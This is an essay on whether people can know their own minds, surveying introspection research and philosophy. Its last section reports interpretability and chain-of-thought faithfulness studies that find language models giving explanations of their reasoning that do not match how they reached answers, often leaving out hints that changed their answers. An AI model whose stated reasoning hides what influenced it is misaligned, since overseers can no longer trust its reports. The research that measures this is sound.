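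Alison Gopnik relied on evidence from children. In one kind of test, a child sees a sweet box and says there are sweets in it, then opens it and finds pencils. Young children often say they had thought all along that there were pencils inside. They learn to report their own earlier mistake at about the same age as they learn that another child would make it. Gopnik argues that if children could observe their own beliefs, they should learn to report their own mistake sooner. But the child no longer has the mistaken belief when the experimenter asks about it. The child may have known what she believed at the time and be unable to remember it, or she may not yet understand that a belief can be false.

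### Carruthers' argument

The most detailed defence of self-interpretation is Peter Carruthers' book *The Opacity of Mind*. Carruthers (2011) summarises its main argument, which can be set out as follows:

1. People have a "mindreading" faculty that works out what others think from what they say and do and from the situation they are in.
2. This faculty receives only sensory information, which includes inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings as well as sights and sounds. It does not receive judgments or decisions themselves.
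3. When people have cues that would mislead them about someone else's attitudes, they make similar mistakes about their own.
4. The best explanation is that they use the same faculty on themselves and have no other access to their attitudes.
5. So people know what they believe, want and decide only by interpreting sensory evidence.

Carruthers uses "attitudes" to mean any thoughts whose content can follow the word "that", such as the belief that whales are mammals, not just likes and dislikes. He accepts in the book's preface, available on the University of Maryland's *Cover Blurb* page, that future discoveries could overturn the theory.

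On this theory, Ruth knows that she has a headache without interpreting anything, because the faculty receives sensations directly. She learns that she believes it will rain by hearing herself say so in inner speech or seeing herself reach for an umbrella. She explains her choice of stockings the way she would explain another shopper's. She misses her bias because she tells herself in inner speech that accents don't matter, and takes this at face value.

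A colleague might not take her word for it. Carruthers explains the difference by two shortcuts that he thinks are built into the mindreading faculty. One is to assume that people are in the mental states they think they are in, and the other is to assume that they aren't in the ones they think they aren't in. A listener will sometimes override these shortcuts because people can lie. When Ruth interprets herself, she rarely has reason to suspect a lie, so she accepts her first interpretation without noticing that she has made one. Inner speech also seldom seems ambiguous. If she tells herself that she must go to the bank, the idea of money is already active in her mind, so it doesn't occur to her that she might mean a riverbank.

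### The essay on tuition fees

Most of the support for the third premise comes from experiments in which people report attitudes they probably did not have. In a typical one, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. Some have to write it, while others sign a form saying they have freely agreed to. Both groups argue about equally well, but afterwards only those who think they had a choice say they are less opposed to higher fees, or even in favour.

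Bem could say that the students drew conclusions from their behaviour, but other results are harder for him to explain. People feel bad after choosing to write such an essay, and feel better once they report an attitude that fits it. They may even change the attitude they report after arguing for something they believe, if they think their essay will have bad consequences. And if the researchers first ask how important the issue is, students tend to say it is unimportant, and then report that they oppose higher fees as much as ever. They seem to take the first opportunity to make what they did look less bad.

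Carruthers concludes that the students say whatever feels best and then believe what they hear themselves say. If they could observe that they still opposed higher fees, they would know they were lying, which ought to make them feel worse.

The philosopher Dominic Murphy, who shares most of Carruthers' views, suggests that the students may really have changed their minds when asked the question, and then reported their new belief correctly. They would be wrong only about why they had changed. Carruthers replies that nobody has described a mechanism by which a question would do this. But people often change their minds for bad reasons, and Carruthers himself thinks that the students end up with a false belief about what they believe. If discomfort can produce that belief, it is not obvious why it couldn't also produce a new opinion about fees. The experiments therefore support his theory less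 strongly than he suggests, although they are good evidence that people don't know why their answers changed.

A defender of inner sense can also say that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes observe their attitudes directly. Carruthers objects that no one has given a good account of when they do which. The philosopher Georges Rey thinks no general account is needed. He suggests that the brain attaches tags to its thoughts, much as a computer adds ".doc" or ".jpg" to a file name. People can read these tags but often pay no attention to them, just as they can miss something in plain view. Carruthers thinks this could explain any mistake after the event, whereas his own theory predicts which mistakes people will make.

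### Thoughts without words

Rey lay awake one night thinking about an argument with a neighbour. The images in his mind would have fitted resentment of what she had said, shame at what he had said, or irritation with the city for not marking the boundary between their properties. Yet he had no doubt which he felt. He had no behaviour to interpret, and he did not hear himself say "I resent her".

Carruthers replies that Rey had his feelings as evidence as well as the images, and that nobody has measured how accurate people are in such cases. That is fair, since Rey could not independently check whether he was right. But if the feeling of resentment differs from the feeling of shame, and Rey could feel the difference directly, he did not have to interpret much.

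Russell Hurlburt's random beeps provide more systematic evidence. People sometimes report that they were having a definite thought without any words or images, which Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking. One woman was wondering whether the friend coming to collect her would drive his car or his truck. She was sure of the question, although she had neither said it to herself nor pictured either vehicle. If she was right, it is hard to see what sensory evidence she could have interpreted.

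Carruthers thinks that people in these studies interpret themselves so quickly that they don't notice. A woman standing in front of a box of cereal when the beep sounds could conclude that she was wondering whether to buy it, and so could anyone watching her. This is plausible for the cereal but less so for the truck, because nothing in the woman's surroundings would suggest such a specific question. Carruthers could still say that she had forgotten a brief image or phrase, or made up the thought when asked. Because Hurlburt can't check the reports, these cases count against Carruthers only as far as one trusts people to describe a single moment accurately.

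### When people do better than observers

In the study of homes and films, people described their own priorities better than observers who had watched the same choices. Carruthers can accept this, because the person choosing may have said "not another tiny kitchen" to herself, which the observer couldn't hear.

In a 2010 study by Asher Koriat and Rakefet Ackerman, people learned pairs of items, spending as long as they liked on each. They correctly expected to forget the pairs that had taken longest. People who only watched someone else learning expected the opposite, presumably because they thought more study improves memory. A commenter on Carruthers' summary argues that the learners were not applying a theory about minds, since none of them could say afterwards that they had used study time as a clue. Carruthers could reply that the interpretation was unconscious and that the learners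 had felt how hard each pair was. Such feelings can also mislead. People asked to recall twelve events from their childhood rate their memory of it as worse than people asked for only six do, because recalling twelve is harder, while an observer is more impressed by someone who recalls twelve.

Carruthers thinks it is an open question whether people are generally more reliable about their own attitudes than about other people's. Allen and May, in *Does opacity undermine privileged access?*, doubt that his theory can clearly preserve any advantage in judging one's own attitudes. Under the theory, people could do better than observers because they have more evidence, or no better because the extra evidence may mislead them. Comparing people with observers is therefore not a very good test of the theory. A better test would be to find cues that should mislead everyone and see whether people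 are ever immune to them when judging themselves.

### Looking at the weather

Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts as if they had asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency method. A person who uses it doesn't look into her mind at all, so it is unrelated to Descartes' doctrine of self-transparency.

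Alex Byrne describes the method as following a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. Ruth sees dark clouds, concludes that it will rain, and then concludes that she believes it will rain. This looks like bad reasoning, because clouds are evidence about the weather, not about Ruth. But she can follow the rule only if she has concluded that it will rain, and anyone who has concluded that believes it. So her conclusion about herself is true even if it doesn't rain.

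Richard Moran thinks Ruth is doing more than inferring. When someone asks her what she believes, she usually makes up her mind, and she knows the answer because she has just settled it. This account fits questions she has never considered, but it is less helpful when someone wants to know what she already thought. The method also isn't enough on its own to explain how a person knows she has no opinion. Ruth knows she believes neither that the number of stars is even nor that it is odd, but she can't learn this from a fact about the stars.

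Carruthers thinks the method faces a dilemma. When Ruth asks herself whether it will rain, she may answer in inner speech, and then she has to interpret her own words. Or she may judge silently, and then she needs an inner sense to tell her that she has done so. Byrne replies in his review of *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A man who hears his kettle whistling can conclude that the water is boiling without first noticing that he believes the kettle is whistling. Ruth can likewise reason from "it will rain" without first detecting that she believes it. This seems right, because otherwise nobody could draw any conclusion without introspecting first.

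The headache is harder to explain this way. Ruth could attend to her head, as she attended to the clouds, and find that it hurts. But a man who has lost a foot can still have a pain that seems to be in it, so he can't learn of the pain from the state of the foot. Some philosophers extend the method to perception, where it has a similar problem. Ruth can't conclude that she sees a tomato just because there is one in front of her, since she might know it's there only by touch.

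The method fails with the stockings for a different reason. If someone asks Ruth why she chose that pair, she will look at the stockings and consider what is good about them. That is a sensible way to find reasons *for* the choice, and if she had compared different pairs and acted on those reasons, her answer would also explain what she did. But she can't discover the effect of position this way, because being on the right doesn't make the stockings any better.

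The method could even mislead Ruth about her bias. To find out whether she thinks less of applicants with accents, she considers whether an accent makes someone worse at the job, and correctly decides that it doesn't. She now knows what she believes about accents, but her marks show that she doesn't act on that belief. She could learn this from a spreadsheet of her marks, though she would then know it only as a stranger would, which Moran thinks is not enough.

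### What if there is nothing to find?

All three accounts assume that people usually have mental states they can be right or wrong about. Carruthers says explicitly that individual beliefs are real structures in the brain. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the behavioural scientist Nick Chater denies that people have a hidden store of beliefs and motives. He thinks the brain makes up thoughts one at a time, drawing on memories of what the person thought and did before. In his view, many processes are unconscious, such as those that enable people to see, but there are no unconscious thoughts to uncover.

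Chater compares people with fictional characters. Readers can argue about why Anna Karenina threw herself under a train, but there is no further fact about her motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote. If a real woman had survived such an attempt, Chater thinks, her own explanation would also be an interpretation, and so would her psychoanalyst's. His argument is roughly this:

1. People's explanations of what they believe and want are full of gaps and contradictions, and change with the way one asks.
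2. If people were reading their explanations off a store of settled beliefs and motives, the explanations should fit together much better.
3. So people mostly invent them when asked.

Choice blindness seems to support Chater, since people readily defend a choice they didn't make. But the second premise is doubtful. A person could have settled beliefs and be bad at reporting them, as most of the evidence on introspection suggests. People also give the same answer year after year to many questions, such as where they were born. Chater can say they are repeating earlier answers from memory. But a memory that reliably makes someone say and write on forms that she was born in Leeds is hard to distinguish from a belief.

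If Chater is right, Ruth isn't hiding a true motive from herself when she praises the stockings, because she never had one. She would still be wrong to say that their position made no difference, since it could affect her choice without a hidden motive. Her bias would be a pattern in how she responds to foreigners rather than a secret opinion of them. Searching her mind for that opinion would be pointless, but the applicants would still have received lower marks.

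### How the accounts fit the evidence

The table compares how well each account explains some of the main findings. The entries are judgments, and a defender of any account could add assumptions to improve its entries.

| Finding | Inner sense | Self-interpretation | Transparency method |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know at once that they have a headache | Well | Badly, unless sensations are an exception, as for Carruthers | Badly |
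| People can say what they believe about the weather while sitting still | Well | Fairly well, if inner speech or images provide the evidence | Very well |
| People and outsiders give the same wrong reasons for a choice | Badly | Very well | Fairly well; both consider what would be a good reason |
| People report how much they cared about size or rent better than observers can | Well | Fairly well, if they had extra evidence | Fairly well, if they still care about the same things |
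| When opinions and implicit attitudes conflict, people's predictions of their test scores follow their opinions | Badly, if the implicit attitude is something an inner sense should detect | Well | Well |
| People report thoughts without words or images | Well | Badly | Neither well nor badly |

None of the three accounts does well on every row of the table, which suggests that people use more than one method. Eric Schwitzgebel goes further and doubts that there is any single process of introspection. He compares it to taking in a poster at a conference, for which people use their eyes, their memory and what they already know about the subject. Carruthers would object that a theory with one method is simpler than one with several. But his own theory already treats headaches differently from beliefs, and he accepts that Ruth can answer "Do you believe that it will rain?" by consulting what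 she knows about the weather. He insists only that she doesn't know what she believes until she has heard her own answer.

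## Whether the Socratic injunction can be followed

Ruth could not discover by introspection that the position of the stockings had affected her choice, or that she gave applicants with a foreign accent lower marks. If everyone misses such things about themselves, the command to know oneself may be impossible to obey. The argument for this can be set out as follows:

1. To know oneself, a person has to know what moves them, meaning what makes them think, choose and act as they do.
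2. Much of what moves people is subconscious.
3. People cannot introspect on subconscious processes.
4. Introspection is the only way to know one's own mind.
5. So people cannot know much of what moves them, and cannot fully know themselves.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Considerable evidence supports the second and third, so anyone defending the injunction will do better to question the first and fourth.

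### Which kind of self-knowledge

The philosopher Quassim Cassam distinguishes trivial from substantial self-knowledge. Knowing that you believe you are wearing socks is trivial self-knowledge. Substantial self-knowledge includes knowledge of your character, aptitudes and deepest values, according to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Cassam's book *Self-Knowledge for Humans*. Cassam complains that philosophers write almost entirely about the trivial kind, although other people care far more about the substantial kind.

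He treats the difference between the two as a matter of degree. Self-knowledge is more substantial the more easily a person can get it wrong, the more evidence and effort it takes, and the more it matters to how she lives. She may also resist it because it conflicts with her picture of herself. A woman who is thinking of joining the army has good reason to find out whether she is a coward. That is harder for her to answer than whether she thinks it is Tuesday, and her brother may know the answer better than she does.

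The injunction is about substantial self-knowledge, since Socrates mostly asked people about their abilities, their ignorance and their character. The first premise is therefore only partly true. A man can know that he is a poor swimmer, or that he knows nothing about medicine, without knowing anything about his motives. He does need to know something about his motives to know his character, because a man who gives to charity only when someone is watching isn't generous. But he needs to know only that being watched makes the difference, not how it leads him to give.

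The first premise is most plausible as a claim about the causes of what people do, but the evidence that people can't introspect is strongest for the mental steps between those causes and their actions. Someone who accepts the argument may have confused the two. The argument is still worth taking seriously, because people often miss the causes too, as the shoppers did.

The third premise is true almost by definition if a subconscious process is one whose steps a person cannot report. That makes the second premise harder to establish, because researchers have to show that people can't report an influence, and often they have shown only that people didn't report it. The students in the guided interviews, for example, could describe far more of their thinking than people usually do. Still, nobody seems able to report how they recognise a face. Even if the second premise is true of only some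 important influences, people could never learn about them if introspection were the only way to know one's own mind.

### What friends know

In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the personality psychologist Simine Vazire tested whether other people know some things about us better than we do. She asked 165 people to rate their own personalities, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them as well. She predicted that people would judge themselves more accurately than others would on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety. She expected others to be better judges of traits that people very much want to have, such as intelligence, because wanting a trait makes it hard to be objective about whether one has it.

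To check the ratings, she needed a measure of each trait that did not depend on anyone's opinion. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes some of the tests. The volunteers took an IQ test and joined a leaderless group discussion so that the researchers could see who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, in a cramped room before a stern experimenter. Coders watched films of the speeches and noted signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand and mouth movements.

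In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Vazire reports that people rated their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, but that friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. The two did equally well on talkativeness and assertiveness, and even strangers were about as good at recognising an extrovert.

Friends were not more accurate because they were less flattering. They gave rosier ratings than people gave themselves. But the friends of the most intelligent people were the most flattering, so their ratings still put people in roughly the right order. Suppose three people have IQs of 95, 110 and 125:

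| | Ana | Bill | Cleo | Average error | Correlation with IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IQ | 95 | 110 | 125 | | |
| Friends' estimate | 120 | 130 | 140 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Own estimate | 115 | 105 | 110 | 13 | −.5 |

The friends' estimates are further from the truth, but anyone who compared the three friends' estimates could tell who was the most intelligent, whereas the people's own estimates would point to the wrong person. Ana will therefore learn little by asking her friend whether she is clever, since he will say yes. She would learn more by asking someone who knows all three people which one that person would ask for help with a difficult contract.

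Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested a similar idea on 448 Austrian pupils. Each pupil took tests of six abilities and gave a self-rating on each, and two classmates rated the pupil too. The table gives the correlations between the ratings and the test scores.

| Ability | Self, age 14 | Classmates, age 14 | Self, age 18 | Classmates, age 18 |
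|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | .08 | .26 | .19 | .28 |
| Numerical | .43 | .46 | .53 | .36 |
| Spatial | .10 | .14 | .31 | .16 |
| Creativity | .34 | .22 | .32 | .28 |
| Managing one's own emotions | .37 | .02 | .39 | .13 |
| Managing other people's emotions | .46 | −.01 | .48 | .19 |

Most of the researchers' predictions failed. They had expected classmates to be better judges of creativity, as friends were in Vazire's study, but the pupils themselves were at least as accurate. Classmates had a clear advantage only in judging the verbal ability of 14-year-olds, and even those ratings were not very accurate. But the design favoured the pupils, who rated themselves on each ability immediately after taking the test for it and could take into account how it had gone. The classmates gave their ratings at the end of the session, and many were not close friends because the researchers had picked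 them at random. *Believing in one's abilities* summarises later work in which other people were again often better than the self at judging verbal intelligence, but usually worse at judging emotional abilities.

Tests in a laboratory or a classroom may be a poor guide to how someone behaves on an ordinary day. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl had people spend four days carrying a recorder that switched on at intervals. They compared the recordings with how the participants and people close to them had described the participants' usual behaviour. The two sets of descriptions were about equally accurate overall, though participants were better judges of how much they argued, and others of how often they went to class. In *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, Beer and Vazire (2017) tested Vazire's model again by recording 87 people for two days and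 found only modest effects.

Vazire thinks that our friends know us about as well as we know ourselves, on average, but know different things. That is enough to make the fourth premise false. If a man's friends agree that he is less funny than he thinks, he can learn something about himself from them that he hadn't learned by introspection, although they can't observe his mental processes either.

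He can also ask several friends. According to *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, part of a W. W. Norton textbook on personality, the average rating of two or three acquaintances is sometimes more accurate than a person's own. One friend may be too kind and another may hold a grudge, but their mistakes partly cancel out. If he asked himself three times instead, he would probably make the same mistake each time.

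But people don't readily use what others tell them about themselves. Vazire reports that small amounts of feedback hardly changed how people saw themselves, so a person may need more than one honest conversation. Galen had the same worry about people who trust their own assessment.

### Watching what one does

A person can also learn about herself from her own behaviour, but the Norton textbook explains why this is harder than it sounds. Suppose an airport clerk is rude to you, and you take your boarding pass and leave. You learn very little about yourself, because leaving seems the obvious thing to do. If you had watched one passenger shrug and another turn red and shout, you would have learned something about both. Whether someone is patient depends on how others behave in the same situation, and we rarely see anyone else in exactly ours.

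The same difficulty can hide good qualities. In January 1982 an airliner crashed into the Potomac River in Washington. Lenny Skutnik, a government clerk on his way home, saw a survivor slipping under the water and dived in to save her. He was reluctant to take any credit and said he had acted without thinking. What he did was unusual compared with what the dozens of other people standing on the shore did, but his thoughts at the time were about a woman who needed help.

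Looking back over a longer period can make a pattern easier to see. In a study of American veterans with a drinking problem, men who had recently relapsed tended to blame a bad day at work or a quarrel with their wife. As time passed, they became more likely to see the relapse as part of a lasting pattern. They might have been repeating what their therapists told them, but a man who has relapsed after several quarrels has better evidence of a pattern than he had after the first.

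Ruth could do better by checking her marks than by waiting for a pattern to emerge. Suppose she finds that she gave 30 applicants with a foreign accent an average of 5.8 out of 10, and 30 others an average of 6.9. This doesn't show that she is biased, because the others may have given better answers. So she asks a colleague to type out all the answers without names, and she marks them again some months later. If the gap falls to 0.1, something she heard or saw in the interviews probably lowered the first group's marks, and the accent is an obvious explanation.

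Everyday life rarely offers a comparison like the one that revealed the effect of the stockings' position, but Ruth has arranged one for herself. She now knows much more about what influences her, although she still has no idea how hearing an accent led her to choose a lower number.

### A record of predictions

Writing predictions down helps people find out how far to trust their own judgment, because they can easily forget how sure they were. Suppose Leila, who manages building projects, writes down 100 claims over a year, such as "the client will sign by Friday", and gives each an 80% chance of being true. At the end of the year, she finds that 62 came true.

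overconfidence = 80% − 62% = 18 percentage points

She might have been unlucky. If each claim really had an 80% chance, the number that came true would still vary from year to year. The standard error measures how far the percentage would typically be from 80 by luck alone:

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

Her result is 18/4 = 4.5 standard errors below what she expected. If each claim had an 80% chance of being right and the claims were independent, she would get 62 or fewer right about once in 40,000 such years. This is strong evidence that she is overconfident, and she obtained it without observing how she made any of her predictions.

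Leila can learn more by sorting the claims. Suppose 50 were about when her own team would finish something, and 24 of those came true (48%). The other 50 were about clients and suppliers, and 38 of those came true (76%), which is close enough to 80% for luck to explain the difference. So she seems to be overconfident mainly about her own team, which does much to narrow down the cause. She should check this on next year's predictions, since anyone who sorts a hundred claims in enough ways will eventually find a difference by chance.

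A short record proves little, because with only ten claims she would get six or fewer right about one time in eight even if her 80% was correct. A hundred claims may also be worth far fewer if they depend on the same thing. If one strike delayed 20 deliveries, she made closer to one mistake than 20. She also has to word each claim clearly enough that she can't decide afterwards that it more or less came true. And the record can't show whether she is too hopeful, forgets past delays or likes to sound decisive, because any of these could produce the same score of 62.

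Even so, a record of this kind can show whether a person thinks she knows what she doesn't know, which mattered a great deal to Socrates. But it works only for claims that time or measurement can settle, so Leila can't use it to find out whether she is right about what justice is.

### Questioning one's own beliefs

For questions like that, Socrates used the elenchus, his method of questioning people until claims that they accepted proved inconsistent. It can be set out in general terms:

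1. A person claims that *p*.
2. The questioner asks whether he also accepts *q* and *r*, and he says that he does.
3. The questioner shows him that if *q* and *r* are true, *p* must be false.
4. So *p*, *q* and *r* cannot all be true, and at least one of his beliefs is wrong.

Suppose Martin says that a good person always puts friends first. He also thinks that a nurse was right to report her best friend for stealing morphine from patients, and that in doing so she did not put her friend first. He can't go on believing all three, so he may decide that loyalty has limits or that the nurse should have kept quiet.

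Nobody had to know how Martin came to believe any of this. He may have learned to value loyalty from his father, at school, or from gangster films, but the beliefs conflict whatever their origin. The method uses only what Martin thinks, so it works even if Carruthers is right about how Martin knows his own thoughts. If Chater is right that Martin had no settled belief about loyalty until someone asked, the questions can still show him that he can't defend all his answers at once.

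The elenchus can't show which of Martin's conflicting beliefs is false. Even if his beliefs were all consistent, they could still be false. He may also say what he thinks he ought to believe, in which case the questions will test a position he doesn't hold. Socrates often asked people to say only what they really thought, but he had no way of checking whether they did.

The elenchus also cannot reveal an influence that isn't a belief. However long Socrates questioned Ruth about accents, he would find her opinions consistent. He could make progress only by adding a fact about her behaviour. If she accepts that accents are irrelevant, that she marks fairly, and that she gives the same answers lower marks when she hears the accent, she has a contradiction to resolve.

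### When looking for reasons makes choices worse

Someone might accept all this and still think people are better off without self-examination. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate several brands of strawberry jam and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every attribute of every course both made choices that matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students who did neither.

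Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws people's attention to the wrong things. A student asked why he likes a jam may mention its lumps because they are easy to describe, and then begin to judge the jams by their lumps. Evaluating many attributes also seems to do harm by making the options look more alike than they are.

Experts' preferences may be the wrong standard for judging someone's choice of jam, since a student who dislikes the jam they recommend isn't making a mistake by not choosing it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons need not be harmful, and that the new attitude could even be better informed. They therefore measured how satisfied people were with a poster they had chosen. Those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied some weeks later, which is harder to explain as a difference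 in taste.

The evidence that the effect is general is not very strong. Halberstadt and Levine (1999), among others, also found that deliberation could move people's judgments away from those of experts, but they used different tasks. The jam study had only 49 participants, so it needs a large direct replication, and there seems to be none.

If the effect is real, it counts against one way of trying to know oneself, which is to ask oneself why one likes something. Nisbett and Wilson would expect people to find plausible reasons this way, whether or not those were the real ones. The jam study suggests that people may then act on those reasons. The effect doesn't count against tasting the jams again with the labels covered, asking a friend which jar always runs out first, or keeping a record. It does suggest that Ruth should be careful with her explanation of the stockings, because if she decides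 that she chose them for the weave, she may start to buy stockings for that reason.

### Knowing oneself as a stranger would

Richard Moran's worry applies to the outside routes. Suppose an analyst convinces a woman that she resents her brother, on the good evidence that she forgets his birthday every year and changes the subject whenever anyone praises him. She accepts that she must resent him, but when she thinks about what he has done, she finds nothing to resent. She can say "I resent him" only in the way she might report that a neighbour resents him. Moran would say that she is estranged from her attitude. Normally she could use the transparency method, answering whether she resents him by considering how he has treated her, and her answer would express her attitude as well as describe it.

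This is a real loss, but it doesn't show that she lacks knowledge. She can now write the birthday in her diary and ask herself whether he deserves it when she changes the subject. The worry also doesn't arise for much of what the injunction covers. A man can't settle how well he swims by making a decision, and he misses nothing important if he learns it the way his instructor does.

For some questions, knowing oneself involves making up one's mind. *Distinctive substantial self-knowledge and the possibility of self-improvement* (2023) argues against Cassam that substantial self-knowledge, such as a person's knowledge that she wants a second child, often has a special status that knowledge of other people lacks. Her friends may predict her choice correctly, but she would be avoiding the question if she relied on their prediction to answer it.

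The more serious problem is practical. Cassam has written about overconfidence in doctors, which may be a major cause of wrong diagnoses. He calls it a "stealthy" vice, because an overconfident person is also likely to be overconfident about her own judgment, and so won't look for the fault. Suppose a hospital shows a doctor her record and she accepts that she is overconfident. The next morning she examines a patient and feels 90% sure of the diagnosis. She is looking at the patient's symptoms, which don't remind her of her record. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky noted that people can accept that they have been less accurate than they thought and remain just as confident about their next judgment.

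Cassam concludes that self-knowledge doesn't automatically lead to self-improvement. He would rather rely on procedures that a hospital imposes on all its doctors, such as compulsory checks before a diagnosis becomes final. These could work even if the doctors never learned the reason for them, so on this view only the hospital needs to know about the doctors' overconfidence.

But a person can also impose a procedure on herself. Leila could make it a rule to tell the client 50% whenever she feels 80% sure that her team will finish on time. The rule may never change how sure she feels. It relies on what she knows about herself in the way a stranger would know it, and nobody else has to enforce it, but she would have to check to find out whether she follows it.

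Socrates might not have been satisfied with this, since he wanted people to become better and Leila has only learned to allow for a fault. The elenchus comes closer to what he wanted, and it largely avoids Moran's worry. Martin discovers a conflict between his own beliefs, and he can remove it only by changing his mind about loyalty or about the nurse, which nobody else can do for him.

### The sceptics of self-study

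Some well-known writers have thought it a bad idea to seek self-knowledge. Philosophy Talk's *Against Introspection* mentions that Kant regarded self-knowledge as a gateway to mental illness, that Goethe called the injunction a con because nobody could obey it, and that Mark Twain thought anyone who knew himself would despise himself.

Kant made it a duty to know one's own heart, but in his *Anthropology* of 1798 he warned against habitually spying on one's own involuntary thoughts, which he believed could end in madness. This warning doesn't apply to keeping a record of one's predictions, but it may well apply to watching one's thoughts all day in the hope of discovering one's motives. The evidence on introspection also suggests that such watching wouldn't reveal much about them.

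Goethe similarly suspected that the maxim was a priests' trick to lure people away from activity in the world and into a false contemplation of themselves. He thought that a person knows himself only as far as he knows the world. He would have a strong case for calling the injunction impossible if people could obey it only by looking inward. But Xenophon's Socrates, who told people to find out what they were fit for, could have agreed with most of what Goethe said.

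Twain's remark can be partly tested. *This Examined Life* reports a study that compared people's beliefs about how they behaved with recordings of their daily lives. People with more accurate beliefs had better relationships, according to those who knew them. This held after the researchers controlled for agreeableness, attractiveness and intelligence, so the link wasn't just a result of likeable people finding it easier to face the truth. The link was fairly weak, and good relationships may instead improve self-knowledge, because people with close friends probably hear more of the truth about themselves. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that self-knowledge makes people miserable company.

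Cassam thinks self-knowledge is valuable to the extent that it makes people's lives go better, so some of it may not be worth having. Vazire asks whether you would want to know that you were dull and obnoxious. Someone who could do something about it probably should want to know, but Cassam's view gives someone who couldn't little reason to find out. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *The Intrinsic Value of Self-Knowledge*, disagrees because he thinks self-knowledge is worth having for its own sake.

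## What a language model's explanation of itself shows

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network turns each token so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer changes the numbers, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, and the last layer gives every possible next token a score. A program picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. How each layer changes them depends on the strengths of the network's connections, which training adjusts repeatedly to make the network better at predicting human writing. That writing includes many explanations of how people solved a problem or reached a decision. A model can therefore learn how people usually answer "How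 did you work that out?", even if it works things out differently.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They built a stand-in for part of the network out of 30 million "features". These are patterns of activity that often match something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 9". They then followed which features made others more active, and found two paths working at once:

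1. One path estimates the total. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead, as if through an addition table, to a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. Together the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features active. The reply is partly right, because the model does seem to combine 6 and 9 much as people who know their addition tables do. But the researchers found that it made a rough estimate instead of carrying a one.

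The researchers think the model's explanation of how it adds doesn't match how it actually adds because it learns the two skills in different ways. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learns to add because training adjusts its connections until the sums come out right. Neither process requires the explanation to match what the connections do.

People can give textbook reasons too. Suppose a woman adds 36 and 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, and her son asks how she did it. She may say she carried the one, because that is how schools teach it. Her answer describes a correct way to get 95, but her son could have given it without knowing how she thought, like the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's studies. If he presses her, though, she will probably remember the 60. Lindsey and colleagues report asking the model only one brief question, so they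 did not find out whether better questions would have produced a better answer. It is also unclear whether the model's reply counts as confabulation, because confabulation has to be sincere and we don't know what sincerity would mean for a language model.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its explanation after answering. Many newer models, known as reasoning models, write out their reasoning before they answer, which is more like a person thinking aloud. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines its faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the ones the model actually used.

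One way to test this is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. Researchers then count how often the reasoning admits that the hint made a difference:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning admits the hint's influence / all answers that the hint changed

Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly, but switches to a wrong answer on 80 of them when a hint suggests it. If the hint's influence is acknowledged in its reasoning in 20 of those 80 cases, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. *CRoS* (2026) describes a strict version of the test in which every hint points to a wrong answer and the questions are open-ended, so that a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

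Unlike the experiment with "ocean–moon" and Tide, this test can usually show which answers the hint changed, because researchers can ask the same model the same question without the hint. If a model's answers vary between runs, some would have changed anyway, but repeating the question would show how many.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Anthropic researchers ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought does not necessarily include everything that influenced the answer.

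Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, Qwen3.5-27B, QwQ-32B, MiniMax-M2.5, GPT-OSS-120B, ERNIE-4.5-21B, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, OLMo-3-7B-Think, Nemotron-Nano-9B, Step-3.5-Flash and Seed-1.6-Flash. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, and the hints changed 10,276 answers in all. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. These models are older than today's leading ones, whose rates may differ.

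The percentages are also less exact than they look, because someone has to decide whether a passage admits a hint's influence or merely mentions the hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appeal to a user's opinion, the classifiers sometimes agreed barely more than they would by chance.

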